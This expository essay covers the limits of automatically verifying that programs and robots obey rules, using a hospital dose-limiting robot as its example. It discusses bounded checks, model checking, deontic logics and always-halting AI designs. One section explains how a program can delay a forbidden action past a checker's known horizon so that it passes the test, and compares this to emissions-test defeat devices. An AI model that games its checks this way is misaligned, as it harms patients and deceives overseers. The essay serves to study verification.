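A rule about all inputs is also decidable over a horizon of T steps, because a program can read at most T symbols in that time. But the work grows quickly with T. If the robot reads one bit at each step, a horizon of 60 steps allows more than a billion billion input sequences. Pérez-Acle avoids this problem by fixing the inputs in advance.

The check is exact if something stops the program at step T, because the program then has no later steps in which to break the dose rule. If the program keeps running, the check only tests its behaviour up to step T.

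Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly run programs and record the results. Each instruction uses "gas", and whoever submits a transaction pays for the gas and sets a limit on it. If the program exceeds the limit, the network stops it and cancels its changes. Without a limit, one endless loop could tie up every computer on the network. Pérez-Acle gives this as a working example of a bounded rule. Whether a transaction makes a forbidden payment is decidable, because one can run it until it finishes or runs out of gas. Many wallet programs run this check before the user signs a transaction, although the real result can differ if another transaction changes the shared record first.

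The gas limit covers only one transaction. A program on Ethereum keeps its stored data between transactions, so, like the program of Fox's bus, it could spread a long computation over thousands of them and then make the forbidden payment. The limit makes it easy to tell whether the next transaction breaks a rule, but it gives no practical way to tell whether the program will ever break one.

### A program that uses up the checker's time

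Simulating a program for T steps takes about T steps. At a million steps a second, a horizon of one year is about 3 × 10¹³ steps, so the hospital might prefer a checker that reads the program's text and answers sooner. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than the simulation.

Let D be a checker that takes a program and a number T and always correctly determines whether the program keeps the dose rule for its first T steps. For any T, write a program d that works as follows:

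1. d builds its own text, as Cohen's contrary program can.
2. d runs D on that text and the number T, and gives no doses while it does so.
3. If D's verdict is "acceptable", d gives a double dose. If the verdict is "unacceptable", d stops without giving any.

Suppose D finishes early enough for d to complete the last step within the horizon. If D's verdict is "acceptable", d breaks the rule, and if it is "unacceptable", d keeps the rule, so the verdict is wrong either way. But D is always right, so it must finish too late for d to act on its verdict within T steps.

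To turn this into a number, one needs to know how much slower D runs inside d than it does alone. Let t be the time D takes on this input, and let ℓ be the length of the input in bits. Pérez-Acle assumes that d can prepare the input, run D and read the verdict within c · g(t + ℓ) steps, where c is a constant that depends on D, and g is a polynomial. If d needs at most k more steps to act, then

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − k

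On a standard model of a computer that can reach any memory address in one step, g can be linear. D then needs at least some fixed fraction of T steps once T is large. The theorem therefore rules out a checker whose running time grows much more slowly than T, such as √T. Because the fraction depends on D, a checker that takes T/10 steps is still possible as far as the theorem goes.

The program d is very short. Only the number T changes between versions, and writing T takes about log₂ T bits, or 45 for the one-year horizon. Doubling the horizon adds one bit to d and roughly doubles the minimum time a correct checker needs. Similar programs defeat fast checkers for the other two rules. One publishes the diagnosis after a favourable verdict, and the other stops answering calls.

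The proof adapts the argument for the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Their theorem states that computers can answer more questions given sufficiently more time, and its proof also uses a program that simulates faster programs and contradicts them. The theorem implies that some questions answerable in exponential time cannot be answered in polynomial time. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* therefore calls exponential time provably intractable. It contrasts this with NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved that any question in NP is intractable.

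Pérez-Acle adds that the bounded dose rule is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time when T is written in binary. If every verdict about the rule had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP. Most researchers doubt this, though nobody has disproved it. A regulator who demands proofs from producers might therefore have to reject some programs that keep the rule for T steps, because they have no proof short enough to use.

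These limits apply to the worst case. Many programs, such as one with no instruction for dispensing anything, are easy to judge from their text. But a checker that is faster than simulation on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

### Planning with and without a horizon

Unlimited horizons also cause undecidability in planning under uncertainty, where no program contradicts its checker. Researchers often model such planning as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes at random with known probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state. On the ward, the hidden state might be whether a patient has an infection, the observation a temperature reading, and the choice whether to give an antibiotic or wait.

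*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no procedure can always determine whether there is a plan that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that change state at random as they read a string. The older result is that no procedure can always determine whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with a high enough probability. The paper proves the same for planning with several other goals, including avoiding bad states, which resembles obeying a prohibition.

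This model has a finite number of hidden states, but a plan can have any length, and the agent's estimate of the hidden state can take infinitely many values. Researchers accept unlimited horizons because, as *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* explains, they typically do not know in advance how many steps a goal will take.

If the horizon is fixed, one can list every policy and calculate its probability of success. With two actions and two observations, a policy for ten steps must choose an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Better methods avoid listing them all, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.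 Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, although, unlike with the bounded dose rule, nobody has proved that none exists.

The planning problem is whether a good policy exists, whereas the hospital needs to know whether the one program it has is good. The planning results therefore do not carry over directly to checkers, but in both cases a horizon makes an undecidable question decidable, and answering it can take far too long.

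### Tests on random programs

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a bounded test is wrong about programs that nobody designed to defeat it. He used a simple machine with a few registers that hold whole numbers. Its instructions include adding one to a register, jumping to another line, publishing a value and performing a forbidden operation. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions.

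To measure errors, he needed to know which programs were really safe, and a timeout could not establish this. He classified a program only if it stopped, returned to an earlier configuration, or had another feature that settled the question, such as containing no forbidden instruction. He excluded the rest from the error rates.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The bounded test missed some of these when the horizon was short:

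| Horizon in steps | Unsafe programs that the test passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | None at 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% at 24 instructions |
| 16 | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | None |

The 30.2% is a share of the unsafe programs, which are rare, so the test wrongly passed only about one in 200 of all the 24-instruction programs. Most unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation almost immediately, and the median step was between 2 and 6 at every program length.

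The 128-step horizon missed no violations in the sample, but only because the latest one came at step 123. The sample may have lost some programs with later violations when Pérez-Acle left out the unresolved ones, since programs that run for a very long time before their first violation are also among the hardest to classify. Longer programs also tended to violate the rule later, so a horizon that is long enough for programs of 24 instructions may be too short for programs of 24,000.

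At horizons of 128 steps or more, the confidentiality test passed no program that leaked the secret. But at every horizon from 64 steps up, it rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that complied, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps. All of them publish the same endless sequence whichever value the secret has, but at two different speeds.

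A ward robot might publish "stable" every minute for an uninfected patient and every two minutes for an infected one. Under Pérez-Acle's definition, the two endless reports are identical, but whenever the test stops, one is longer than the other, so the test wrongly treats them as different. Comparing the reports only up to the length of the shorter one would fix this error but would again miss a robot that reveals infections by staying silent.

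### Theorems about typical programs

Mathematicians have also tried to prove that hard cases of the halting problem are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, found a quick method for judging whether certain Turing machines halt. It applies to machines whose tape has a left end and that break down if the reading head moves off that end. The share of these machines that the method can judge approaches 100% as the number of internal states grows.

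The method is to run a machine with n states for n steps and see whether it halts or breaks down before returning to a state it has already used. In a large random machine, each of the first few steps almost always leads to a new state. The instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end of the tape is certain to fall off that end eventually, and the machine breaks down when it does. Nearly all large random machines therefore break down before they repeat a state.

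Hamkins and Miasnikov note that the proof fails if the tape has no end, and they call this dependence on the type of machine unsatisfactory. They also compare the result with the programming language C++. If every text counts as a program, almost all C++ programs contain errors that prevent them from running. Someone who judged only those would be right about nearly every program without knowing anything about the software people use.

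Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, reach a more general result. If a program of N bits stops after exactly t steps, then "how long this program runs" is a short description of t. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits, so a short program that has already run for a very long time can stop only at one of the rare times that do. Calude and Stay prove this for programs still running after about 2²ᴺ steps, up to a constant factor.

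Concluding that such a program will probably never stop also requires an assumption about how likely the various stopping times are. Calude and Stay assume that run times follow a probability distribution that a computer can calculate, and they derive a cut-off time for any chosen error rate. The derivation depends mainly on this assumption, because the chance of a very long run under any such distribution shrinks at a known rate.

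In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) give a reason to doubt Calude and Stay's assumption about run times. They study programming languages that are as concise as possible, up to a constant number of extra bits. In any such language, every method for the halting problem fails on at least some fixed share of programs, however long the programs become. They also estimate how long one must wait until at most a share 2⁻ᵏ of programs are still running but will eventually stop. This wait is roughly the longest run time of any halting program of at most k bits. It grows faster than any computable function of k, so no distribution of the kind Calude and Stay assume can match the actual run times in these languages.

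How many programs are hard therefore depends on the language, as Englert and colleagues suspected. None of these theorems describes the programs that suppliers submit to hospitals.

### Programs that wait on purpose

Many useful programs contain long delays. A backup runs every night, and a certificate expires after a year. A random list of instructions rarely contains such delays. In Pérez-Acle's main sample, the constants go up to 7. One of his designed programs counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 7, this happens at step 17. With d = 2,047, it happens at step 4,097, just after the longest horizon in the experiment. Anyone who knows the hospital's horizon can choose d to delay the operation beyond it, and the program hardly gets any longer.

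Calude and Stay's results do not help with such delays either. Stopping times with short descriptions are rare among all numbers, but they include the ones people choose, such as "after exactly a billion steps".

Car makers have faced accusations of this kind. In 2016 German officials alleged that some Fiat diesel cars reduced their exhaust cleaning after 22 minutes, while the standard emissions test lasted about 20. Fiat Chrysler denied using an illegal device.

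Pérez-Acle also ran the program d against eight checkers, with a separate version of d for each checker and each of eight horizons from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated all T steps and was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time. Two of them simulated half of T or the square root of T steps. Of the remaining five, one searched the text for the forbidden operation, one judged by the program's length, one always approved, one always refused, and one flipped a coin. The coin flips always gave the wrong answer because the experiment used a fixed seed, so d could reproduce them. These results illustrate Theorem 3 but are not independent evidence for it, since the proof already shows that d defeats any checker that finishes early enough.

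The robot that gives a double dose if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is also difficult for a bounded test, although nobody designed it around a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tested a version of this program with horizons from 10 to a million steps, and it passed every time. The longest run checked all the even numbers up to 2,000,004. For comparison, he tested a program that looks for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

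Waiting longer would not settle the matter. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program for Goldbach's conjecture, for which their cut-off time is a number with more than 2,000 digits. They call running such computations hopeless in practice.

A machine can also behave well for a long time before it fails. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. The first counterexample is n = 906,150,257. If a robot tested one value of n each second and gave a double dose when the conjecture failed, it would behave perfectly for more than 28 years before giving its first double dose.

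So a low error rate on random programs gives a hospital some reassurance about accidental faults, provided those faults resemble random ones. It is little evidence about a program whose supplier wants it to pass the test, or about a program that itself looks for ways to pass.

### Harm after the horizon

A bounded rule permits anything after step T. For example, any checker that is always right about the first T steps must approve the program d, because a verdict of "unacceptable" would make d harmless and the verdict wrong. Once approved, d gives the patient the double dose, but the checker has made no mistake because this happens after step T.

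The choice of horizon is therefore partly an ethical choice, even if an engineer makes it to save computing time. A drug that damages the liver over several months passes a test that follows patients for a week. Delayed harm may also fall on people who had no say in the test, such as patients who arrive after the trial has ended.

Planners often use a more gradual cut-off, called discounting, which multiplies the value of each outcome by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay. Madani and colleagues write that their undecidability results extend to approximation, but with discounting a planner can always get within a chosen margin of the best possible total by planning for enough steps that everything later adds up to less than the margin. Discounting has a moral drawback, because distant harms count for almost nothing. At 0.99 per step, a death 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000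 of a death now. Such a planner would accept a large delayed harm in exchange for a small immediate benefit.

The hospital could instead repeat the check while the robot is working, each time simulating the next T steps from the robot's current state. If the hospital can predict the robot's inputs, it will notice a planned double dose T steps ahead, however long the robot has been running. But the warning must leave enough time to act. A car that needs 80 metres to stop but checks only 50 metres ahead will hit an obstacle even though it detects it.

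Stopping the robot at the horizon also works, as it does for a single transaction on Ethereum. Suppose the ward robot shuts down every midnight, erases its memory and starts again, so that no computation lasts longer than a day. This erases any delayed plan from its memory, but the previous day's drugs are still in the patients' blood. The robot could give a dose at 11:50 p.m. and another at 12:10 a.m. without breaking the dose rule in either day's run. To prevent this, it must keep a log of recent doses when it restarts. The dose rule requires only six hours of entries, so the robot can erase older ones and needs only a fixed amount of memory.

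## Finite-state models in verification studies

A robot with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states. Some people conclude that the undecidability theorems do not matter for real computers, since every real computer is finite. Engineers who verify robots make a different claim, that a model with a few states can represent a large program and its environment. The finiteness of computers does not support this claim, so each model needs its own justification.

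### What a fixed memory settles

A memory of m bits can hold 2ᵐ different patterns. Suppose a program with m bits of memory, including the record of its place in the code, runs without outside input for 2ᵐ steps and never gives an early second dose. By then its memory has returned to an earlier pattern, so the program will repeat itself forever and never give one. A program with m bits of memory and no outside input therefore obeys the dose rule if and only if it obeys it for the first 2ᵐ steps (Pérez-Acle, Corollary 4.1).

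Adding inputs from the ward changes little. The robot may now act differently each time it returns to a state, but the shortest route to a violation never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ᵐ steps. The question about the railway switch software also becomes decidable. The undecidability proof needs a program that can keep track of an arbitrarily long input, and m bits of memory cannot count beyond 2ᵐ.

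But 2ᵐ is enormous even for small devices. The processor on an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, has 2 kilobytes of working memory, or 16,384 bits, so the number of possible states has 4,933 digits. Even for 64 bits, enough to store eight letters, a computer visiting a billion states per second would need 584 years to visit them all. Checkers can sometimes avoid visiting states one by one. In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues checked a circuit design with more than 10²⁰ states by representing whole sets of states with formulas. This works best when the design is regular.

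Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 implies that, for a horizon of 2ᵐ steps, a checker that is always right must spend some fixed fraction of 2ᵐ steps on the program d, whose text is only about m bits long. This result does not show that programs with m bits of memory are equally hard to check, because d runs a copy of the checker, which may need far more than m bits of memory. For programs that do run in m bits of memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method is unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out.

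The corollary also sets a minimum for the checker's memory. A checker that is always right about m-bit programs needs at least m bits, minus an allowance that depends on the length of its program text. Otherwise an m-bit robot could contain a copy of the checker and give a double dose whenever the copy approves. About 2m bits are enough, half to simulate the program and half to count its steps. A hospital can easily provide that much memory, but the check would take too long to run.

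### Checking a six-state robot by hand

Engineers therefore usually check a much smaller model. In model checking, a computer determines whether every run through a finite diagram of states and arrows satisfies a given formula. If some run does not, the computer returns it as a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed the method in the early 1980s, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, working independently.

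Here is a model of the ward robot with one patient. It starts in state 1, and each arrow takes one minute.

| State | What is true | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No call, no recent dose | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Call waiting, no recent dose | 3 |
| 3 | The robot answers and gives a dose | 4 |
| 4 | Recent dose, no call | 1, 4 or 5 |
| 5 | Recent dose, call waiting | 6 |
| 6 | Recent dose, the robot answers without giving a dose | 4 |

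The robot is prohibited from giving a dose while its "recent dose" flag is up. The check starts with state 1 and keeps adding every state that an arrow leads to until there are none left to add. This adds states 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The robot gives doses only in state 3, where the flag is down, so the prohibition holds. The check covers runs of every length, which a test with a horizon cannot do.

The check for the duty to answer calls starts with the set of states 3 and 6, where the robot answers, and repeatedly adds any state whose arrows all lead into the set. This adds state 2, whose only arrow leads to 3, and state 5, whose only arrow leads to 6. It does not add 1 or 4, because the robot can stay in either forever. A call is waiting only in states 2 and 5, so the robot answers every call.

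If the supplier changes the design so that a patient who calls during the lockout has to wait until it ends, state 5 has one arrow to itself and one to state 2. The robot can then stay in state 5, so that state is no longer in the set, and the checker returns the run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and so on as a counterexample.

### What the checks cost

How long checking takes depends on the kind of formula. CTL, a common branching-time logic, puts "on every run" or "on some run" before each "always" or "eventually". Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The method above is an example, since it only follows arrows forwards or backwards.

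Linear-time formulas, such as G (call → F answer), can take longer to check. The usual method turns the formula into a machine that tracks which requirements have not yet been met. With k requirements there can be 2ᵏ combinations, so the time can grow in proportion to the size of the model times 2 to the power of the formula's length. CTL*, a logic that combines both kinds of formula, has the same worst case.

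Exponential growth with formula length matters less than it seems, because most formulas are short. The dose rule written with 360 "next" operators would allow a factor of 2³⁶⁰ in theory, but in practice a counter of the minutes since the last dose is enough. The model's size is usually the bigger problem. If a ward has 20 patients and the model follows each of them through six states, the combined model has 6²⁰ states, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Checking confidentiality squares the number of states if the two reports have to match minute by minute, because the checker must then run two copies of the model side by side, one for each diagnosis.

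### False alarms and missing timers

A model over-approximates a program if it allows everything the program can do, and possibly more. So if no run of such a model gives a dose while the flag is up, no run of the program does either. A model with one state in which anything can happen over-approximates every program, but it can't be used to prove properties like this one.

The extra runs can cause false alarms. The six-state model passed the check with the flag, but it fails the hospital's actual rule, which forbids a second dose within 360 minutes. The run 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 gives two doses four minutes apart. The real robot cannot do this because it stays locked until a timer reaches 360. The model leaves out the timer, so it allows the lockout to end after one minute.

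The remedy is to add the detail that rules out the false alarm. With the timer included, each of states 4, 5 and 6 becomes up to 360 states, and the model grows from 6 states to at most 1,083. It then satisfies the actual rule. In 2000 Clarke and colleagues described how to automate this with a program that checks the model, tests any counterexample against the real system, adds detail to the model if the counterexample is false, and repeats.

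For some programs that follow the dose rule, trying every finite model in turn never ends, so this method cannot confirm that all such programs comply. Trying every formal proof has the same limitation.

Missing detail in a model affects checks of duties more than checks of prohibitions. The counterexample for the robot that makes patients wait is also a false alarm, because the real lockout ends within six hours and the duty has no deadline. Leaving out a timer often creates an endless loop like the one in this counterexample, so checking a crude model may fail to prove that the robot fulfils a duty when it does.

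A robot can also break a duty that holds in its model. In state 2 of the model, the robot answers within a minute. Suppose the real program runs a computation T before answering, and the modeller leaves T out because it gives no doses. T cannot cause an early dose, so the prohibition still holds. But if T never stops, the patient never gets an answer. Unless someone proves that T stops, the model needs an arrow from state 2 to itself, and the duty then fails in the model.

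Showing that something is possible in an over-approximation does not prove that it is possible in the real system. The model may contain a run in which the robot reaches a patient even if the real robot cannot.

### A robot that predicts who will fall

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield studied a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action and rejects those with the worst predicted outcomes. Winfield and other colleagues had already built one for e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck tried to reach a target while others, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The first e-puck could save the others by getting in their way, because they were programmed to avoid collisions.

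For the proof, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a language for agents with explicit beliefs and replaced the laboratory with a grid of 25 squares. The hole is in the middle, and at each step each of two people has a 50% chance of moving towards it. Dennis and colleagues do not report the number of states, but three figures on 25 squares have at most 15,625 arrangements. Their model checker runs the actual program through all its possible executions, so the program needs no separate model, although the grid and the people are still modelled.

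The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target, but not that nobody falls, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person in danger. Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker claim for each person, that if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that person never falls. (Read literally, the printed formula requires the danger to last from the first moment. Nobody is in danger then, so the formula would be true of any robot, and one has to rely on the explanation in words.)

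Dennis and colleagues also calculated that the first person never falls and the second falls 71.875% of the time. This is consistent with the proof, because a robot that rescues people whenever it has a path can still move to a place where it has no path. The robot always begins by moving to the far corner, and when both people need help, the hole is between it and the second person. The researchers acknowledge that their engine looks only one action ahead.

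The model's results also differ from those in the laboratory. On the grid, at least one person always survives, and both survive in about 28% of runs. With two people in danger, the physical robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The comparison is inexact because the physical robot scored actions differently and needed time to travel, while the robot on the grid can reach any square in one step. Still, it shows that a result proved for the grid can be far from how a physical robot performs.

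Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This result does not depend on the layout of the grid, so it is better evidence about the engine's choices on a real floor, though it still depends on the predictions being correct.

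### Whether a car has an obligation not to crash

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, instead check whether a model gives a car a particular obligation. They use the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which an agent ought to ensure A if all its best available actions guarantee A, whatever other agents do. The designer assigns a number to each arrow in the model, and these numbers determine the value of each run. The algorithm calculates the best and worst value that can follow each action, discards any action whose best value is below another's worst, and checks whether every remaining action guarantees A. The last step uses CTL*, so the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but only in proportion to the size of the model.

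Researchers applied a model checker for a logic of obligation to a published controller that lets a car join and leave a highway. The controller's designer had proved that no collisions occur if every car uses it. The model checker found that at least one possible run gets the car onto the highway and that at least one never includes a collision. But the car is obliged to avoid collisions only in the state where it has given up trying to enter. In the other states, a reckless driver could hit the car whatever it does, and in this logic an agent is not obliged to ensure what it cannot guarantee alone.

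Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield while another driver is aggressive. When yielding has a high value, the merging car is obligated not to collide at the next step. With different values, refusing to yield becomes one of the best actions, the obligation disappears, and the car is permitted to drive aggressively.

So the check mainly tests whether the designer's numbers have the consequences the designer intended. This is useful because the effects of changing the numbers are hard to see. But the check does not show that a real car will choose the best action, or that the numbers are morally right. On a ward where nurses also give medicine, the same logic would free the robot from any obligation to ensure that patients never get two doses within six hours. The hospital should instead require that the robot itself never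 give the second dose, which the robot can guarantee.

### An aircraft with no forbidden moves

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), Ghosh and Smith modelled an unmanned aircraft that has to take off and avoid obstacles. They label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and their algorithm removes every transition that involves a forbidden action. They then used a standard model checker to answer six questions written in CTL, on models with 3 to 40 obstacles. Each answer took between 41 and 116 milliseconds, and the times rose only slightly as they added obstacles.

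Ghosh and Smith conclude that the method scales, but their experiment gives this limited support. Each new obstacle only adds a piece to a single route, whereas independent moving vehicles would multiply the number of states. Five of the six questions are also only about whether some run exists, such as one in which the aircraft takes off, so the answer could be yes even if the aircraft crashed on every other run. The sixth is whether the aircraft never reaches a distance of 250 metres. None of the six tests whether the aircraft avoids forbidden actions, and the check could not have found a violation because the algorithm had already removed those actions. Someone still has to show that the real aircraft cannot perform them. According to Drechsler and Plump, a 2026 follow-up considers changing surroundings and several agents.

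### Rules for a care robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check the rules before checking a robot against them. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If the person is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

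A model checker finds that these rules can conflict. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute after the fall, but must not call before the fourth. Shortening the ban on calling to one minute removes the conflict. A second tool finds that the robot can never call for someone unconscious after a fall, because an unconscious person cannot agree. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive.

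Calinescu and colleagues then show how to check a design against the rules. In their example, the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool returns a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot calls for help after five minutes instead of four. Calinescu and colleagues do not report the model's size. They made up the fault, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it finds faults that engineers have missed.

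Once a design passes, other tools can translate it into code for the robot, which reduces the risk that a programmer will introduce a new error. But the rule begins with the event "human on floor", which comes from the robot's sensors and software. If the robot mistakes a fallen person for a pile of laundry, the event never occurs, and the robot satisfies the rule even though the person is still on the floor.

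### How much of the world a simple rule involves

The problem extends beyond sensors. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs considered a robot whose only rule is not to knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot has correct information about who owns each tower. It refuses the order "knock down the red tower", but if the operator steers it in front of the tower and then orders it to go straight, it drives into the cans.

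One can add the fact that driving into a tower knocks it down, but the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall onto it. The list of facts grows each time the robot gains a new ability, such as throwing things or repainting the towers. Even with a complete list, the robot would have to work out which consequences matter without going through all of them. This is a version of the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence.

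Briggs also imagines an operator who lies, claiming that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, or that the owner has just given the tower away. A robot that stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order becomes useless to a person who forgot which tower was which. To apply its one rule, the robot therefore needs some idea of what its operator knows and intends.

A model checker could easily handle a room with three towers, but its verdict would not cover a trick the modeller had not thought of. The dose rule has a similar weakness. A nurse might tell the robot that the patient has vomited up the last dose, so it should not count. To act on such reports, the robot needs a model of when nurses are right. A lockout that ignores them is easy to verify but will sometimes refuse a patient who needs medicine.

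### Finite models with undecidable questions

Some questions are undecidable even when the model is finite and perfectly accurate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about, might describe their car's missions better than the logic they used. For example, a formula could state that two ward robots have a joint plan that guarantees an answer to every call, whatever the patients and staff do.

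If both robots can see the whole ward, checking such a formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If each robot sees only part of the ward but remembers everything it has seen, which logicians call imperfect information with perfect recall, no procedure can check every formula on every finite model. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Laurențiu Țiplea published a proof of this in 2011, by reduction from the question of whether a Turing machine runs forever.

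The model has finitely many states, but the robots' memories can grow without limit, and each robot has to act without knowing what the other has seen. Dima and Țiplea use these conditions to build a game that the agents can win only if their choices together describe an endless computation of a given Turing machine, so they have a winning plan exactly when the machine never stops. If each robot acts only on what it currently sees, there are finitely many plans, and a checker can try them all.

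As with planning under uncertainty, the question is whether a plan exists. If the hospital already has finite-state programs for both robots, it can combine them with the model of the ward and check the duty as it would for one robot.

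## Restricted agent architectures in proofs and case studies

The proof of Rice's theorem needs a robot that can run any program T and then misbehave if T stops. A hospital could refuse to consider robots that can do this. Whether it can then check that the remaining robots follow its rules depends on what it forbids, and the most obvious restriction is too weak.

### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems so that they always stop. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a program that receives a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. They prove that no procedure can decide this for every system, using the construction from Rice's theorem.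 (For this to work, a system that never answers has to count as misaligned.)

They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts that come with proofs, instead of inspecting arbitrary systems afterwards, and that every system should reach a final state in a finite number of steps. Their main example is a neural network that takes an input of exactly L bits and does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Alignment is decidable for this network because a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge. This check is infeasible in practice, since even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 dots give about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

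This example limits both the running time and the length of the input. Melo and colleagues attribute the result to the limit on running time, and write that if halting is decidable for a system, so are its other non-trivial properties. This is false in general. Englert and colleagues' switch software always stops, in time proportional to the length of its input, yet no procedure can decide for all such software whether some input makes it misbehave. Pérez-Acle gives a simpler example, a program that takes a number n and outputs 1 if T stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. It stops on every input, and it outputs 0 on every input exactly when T runs forever.

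Programmers can guarantee termination by using a total language, in which every valid program stops. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a simple one called LOOP in 1967. Its only form of repetition is "do this n times", where the program fixes n before the repetition starts. Pérez-Acle's example is easy to write in LOOP, because "simulate T for n steps" has this form. So a hospital that accepted only LOOP programs would know that each one stops, but it still could not decide whether a program ever gives a double dose.

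Stricter limits can make such questions decidable. If no loop may contain another loop, a LOOP program can add two inputs but cannot multiply them. Dionysios Tsichritzis proved in 1970 that an algorithm can decide whether two such programs compute the same function, and therefore whether one ever outputs anything other than 0. Both questions become undecidable again if loops may contain other loops.

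Undecidability does not require loops. Suppose a program reads several whole numbers, puts them into a fixed polynomial, and gives a double dose if the result is 0. It does the same few additions and multiplications every time. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether some whole numbers make it 0. So no checker can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it could ever give a double dose. The difficulty comes from the unlimited size of the inputs. If each number has at most 64 bits, a checker can try every combination.

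### A robot that must eventually shut down

Melo and colleagues are right about one important type of agent: a robot that receives one of finitely many signals at each step and eventually shuts down for good, whatever signals arrive. A checker can follow every possible sequence of signals one step at a time, dropping a sequence once the robot has shut down. If this search never ended, then by a lemma that Dénes Kőnig published in 1927, some endless sequence of signals would keep the robot running forever. No such sequence exists, so the search ends after covering everything the robot could do.

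The switch software does not fit this description. It keeps simulating until its input runs out, so it would run forever on an input that never ended.

One of Melo and colleagues' proposals, a counter that ends the whole run after a fixed number of steps, does guarantee a shutdown. They compare this to biological mortality. With such a counter, the ward robot would fail in its duty to answer every call, because it would answer none after shutting down.

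Their other proposal is to give the system a reward for reaching a good state, minus a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This does not guarantee that the system stops, because it works only if the system chooses whatever scores highest, and someone would have to verify that its program does so. A counter that the system cannot alter works regardless of what the system is trying to achieve.

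Melo and colleagues also consider the objection that real computers are finite, so every question about them is decidable. They reply that checking one computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking. The obstacle is actually time rather than memory, as they recognise when they recommend designs with about 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checks a billion possibilities per second would still need 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰, though a billion such computers could finish in two weeks.

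### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a few components proven to have the desired property, combined only in a few ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property. The method does not depend on termination, and it produces infinitely many acceptable systems without anyone having to check an arbitrary program.

The difficulty is finding combinations that preserve the property. Halting is easy to preserve, because two programs that each stop will also stop when one runs after the other. Most rules about conduct are harder to preserve. For example, if a rule lets a module raise a dose by at most 1 mg, two modules that each obey it can raise the dose by 2 mg when one runs after the other.

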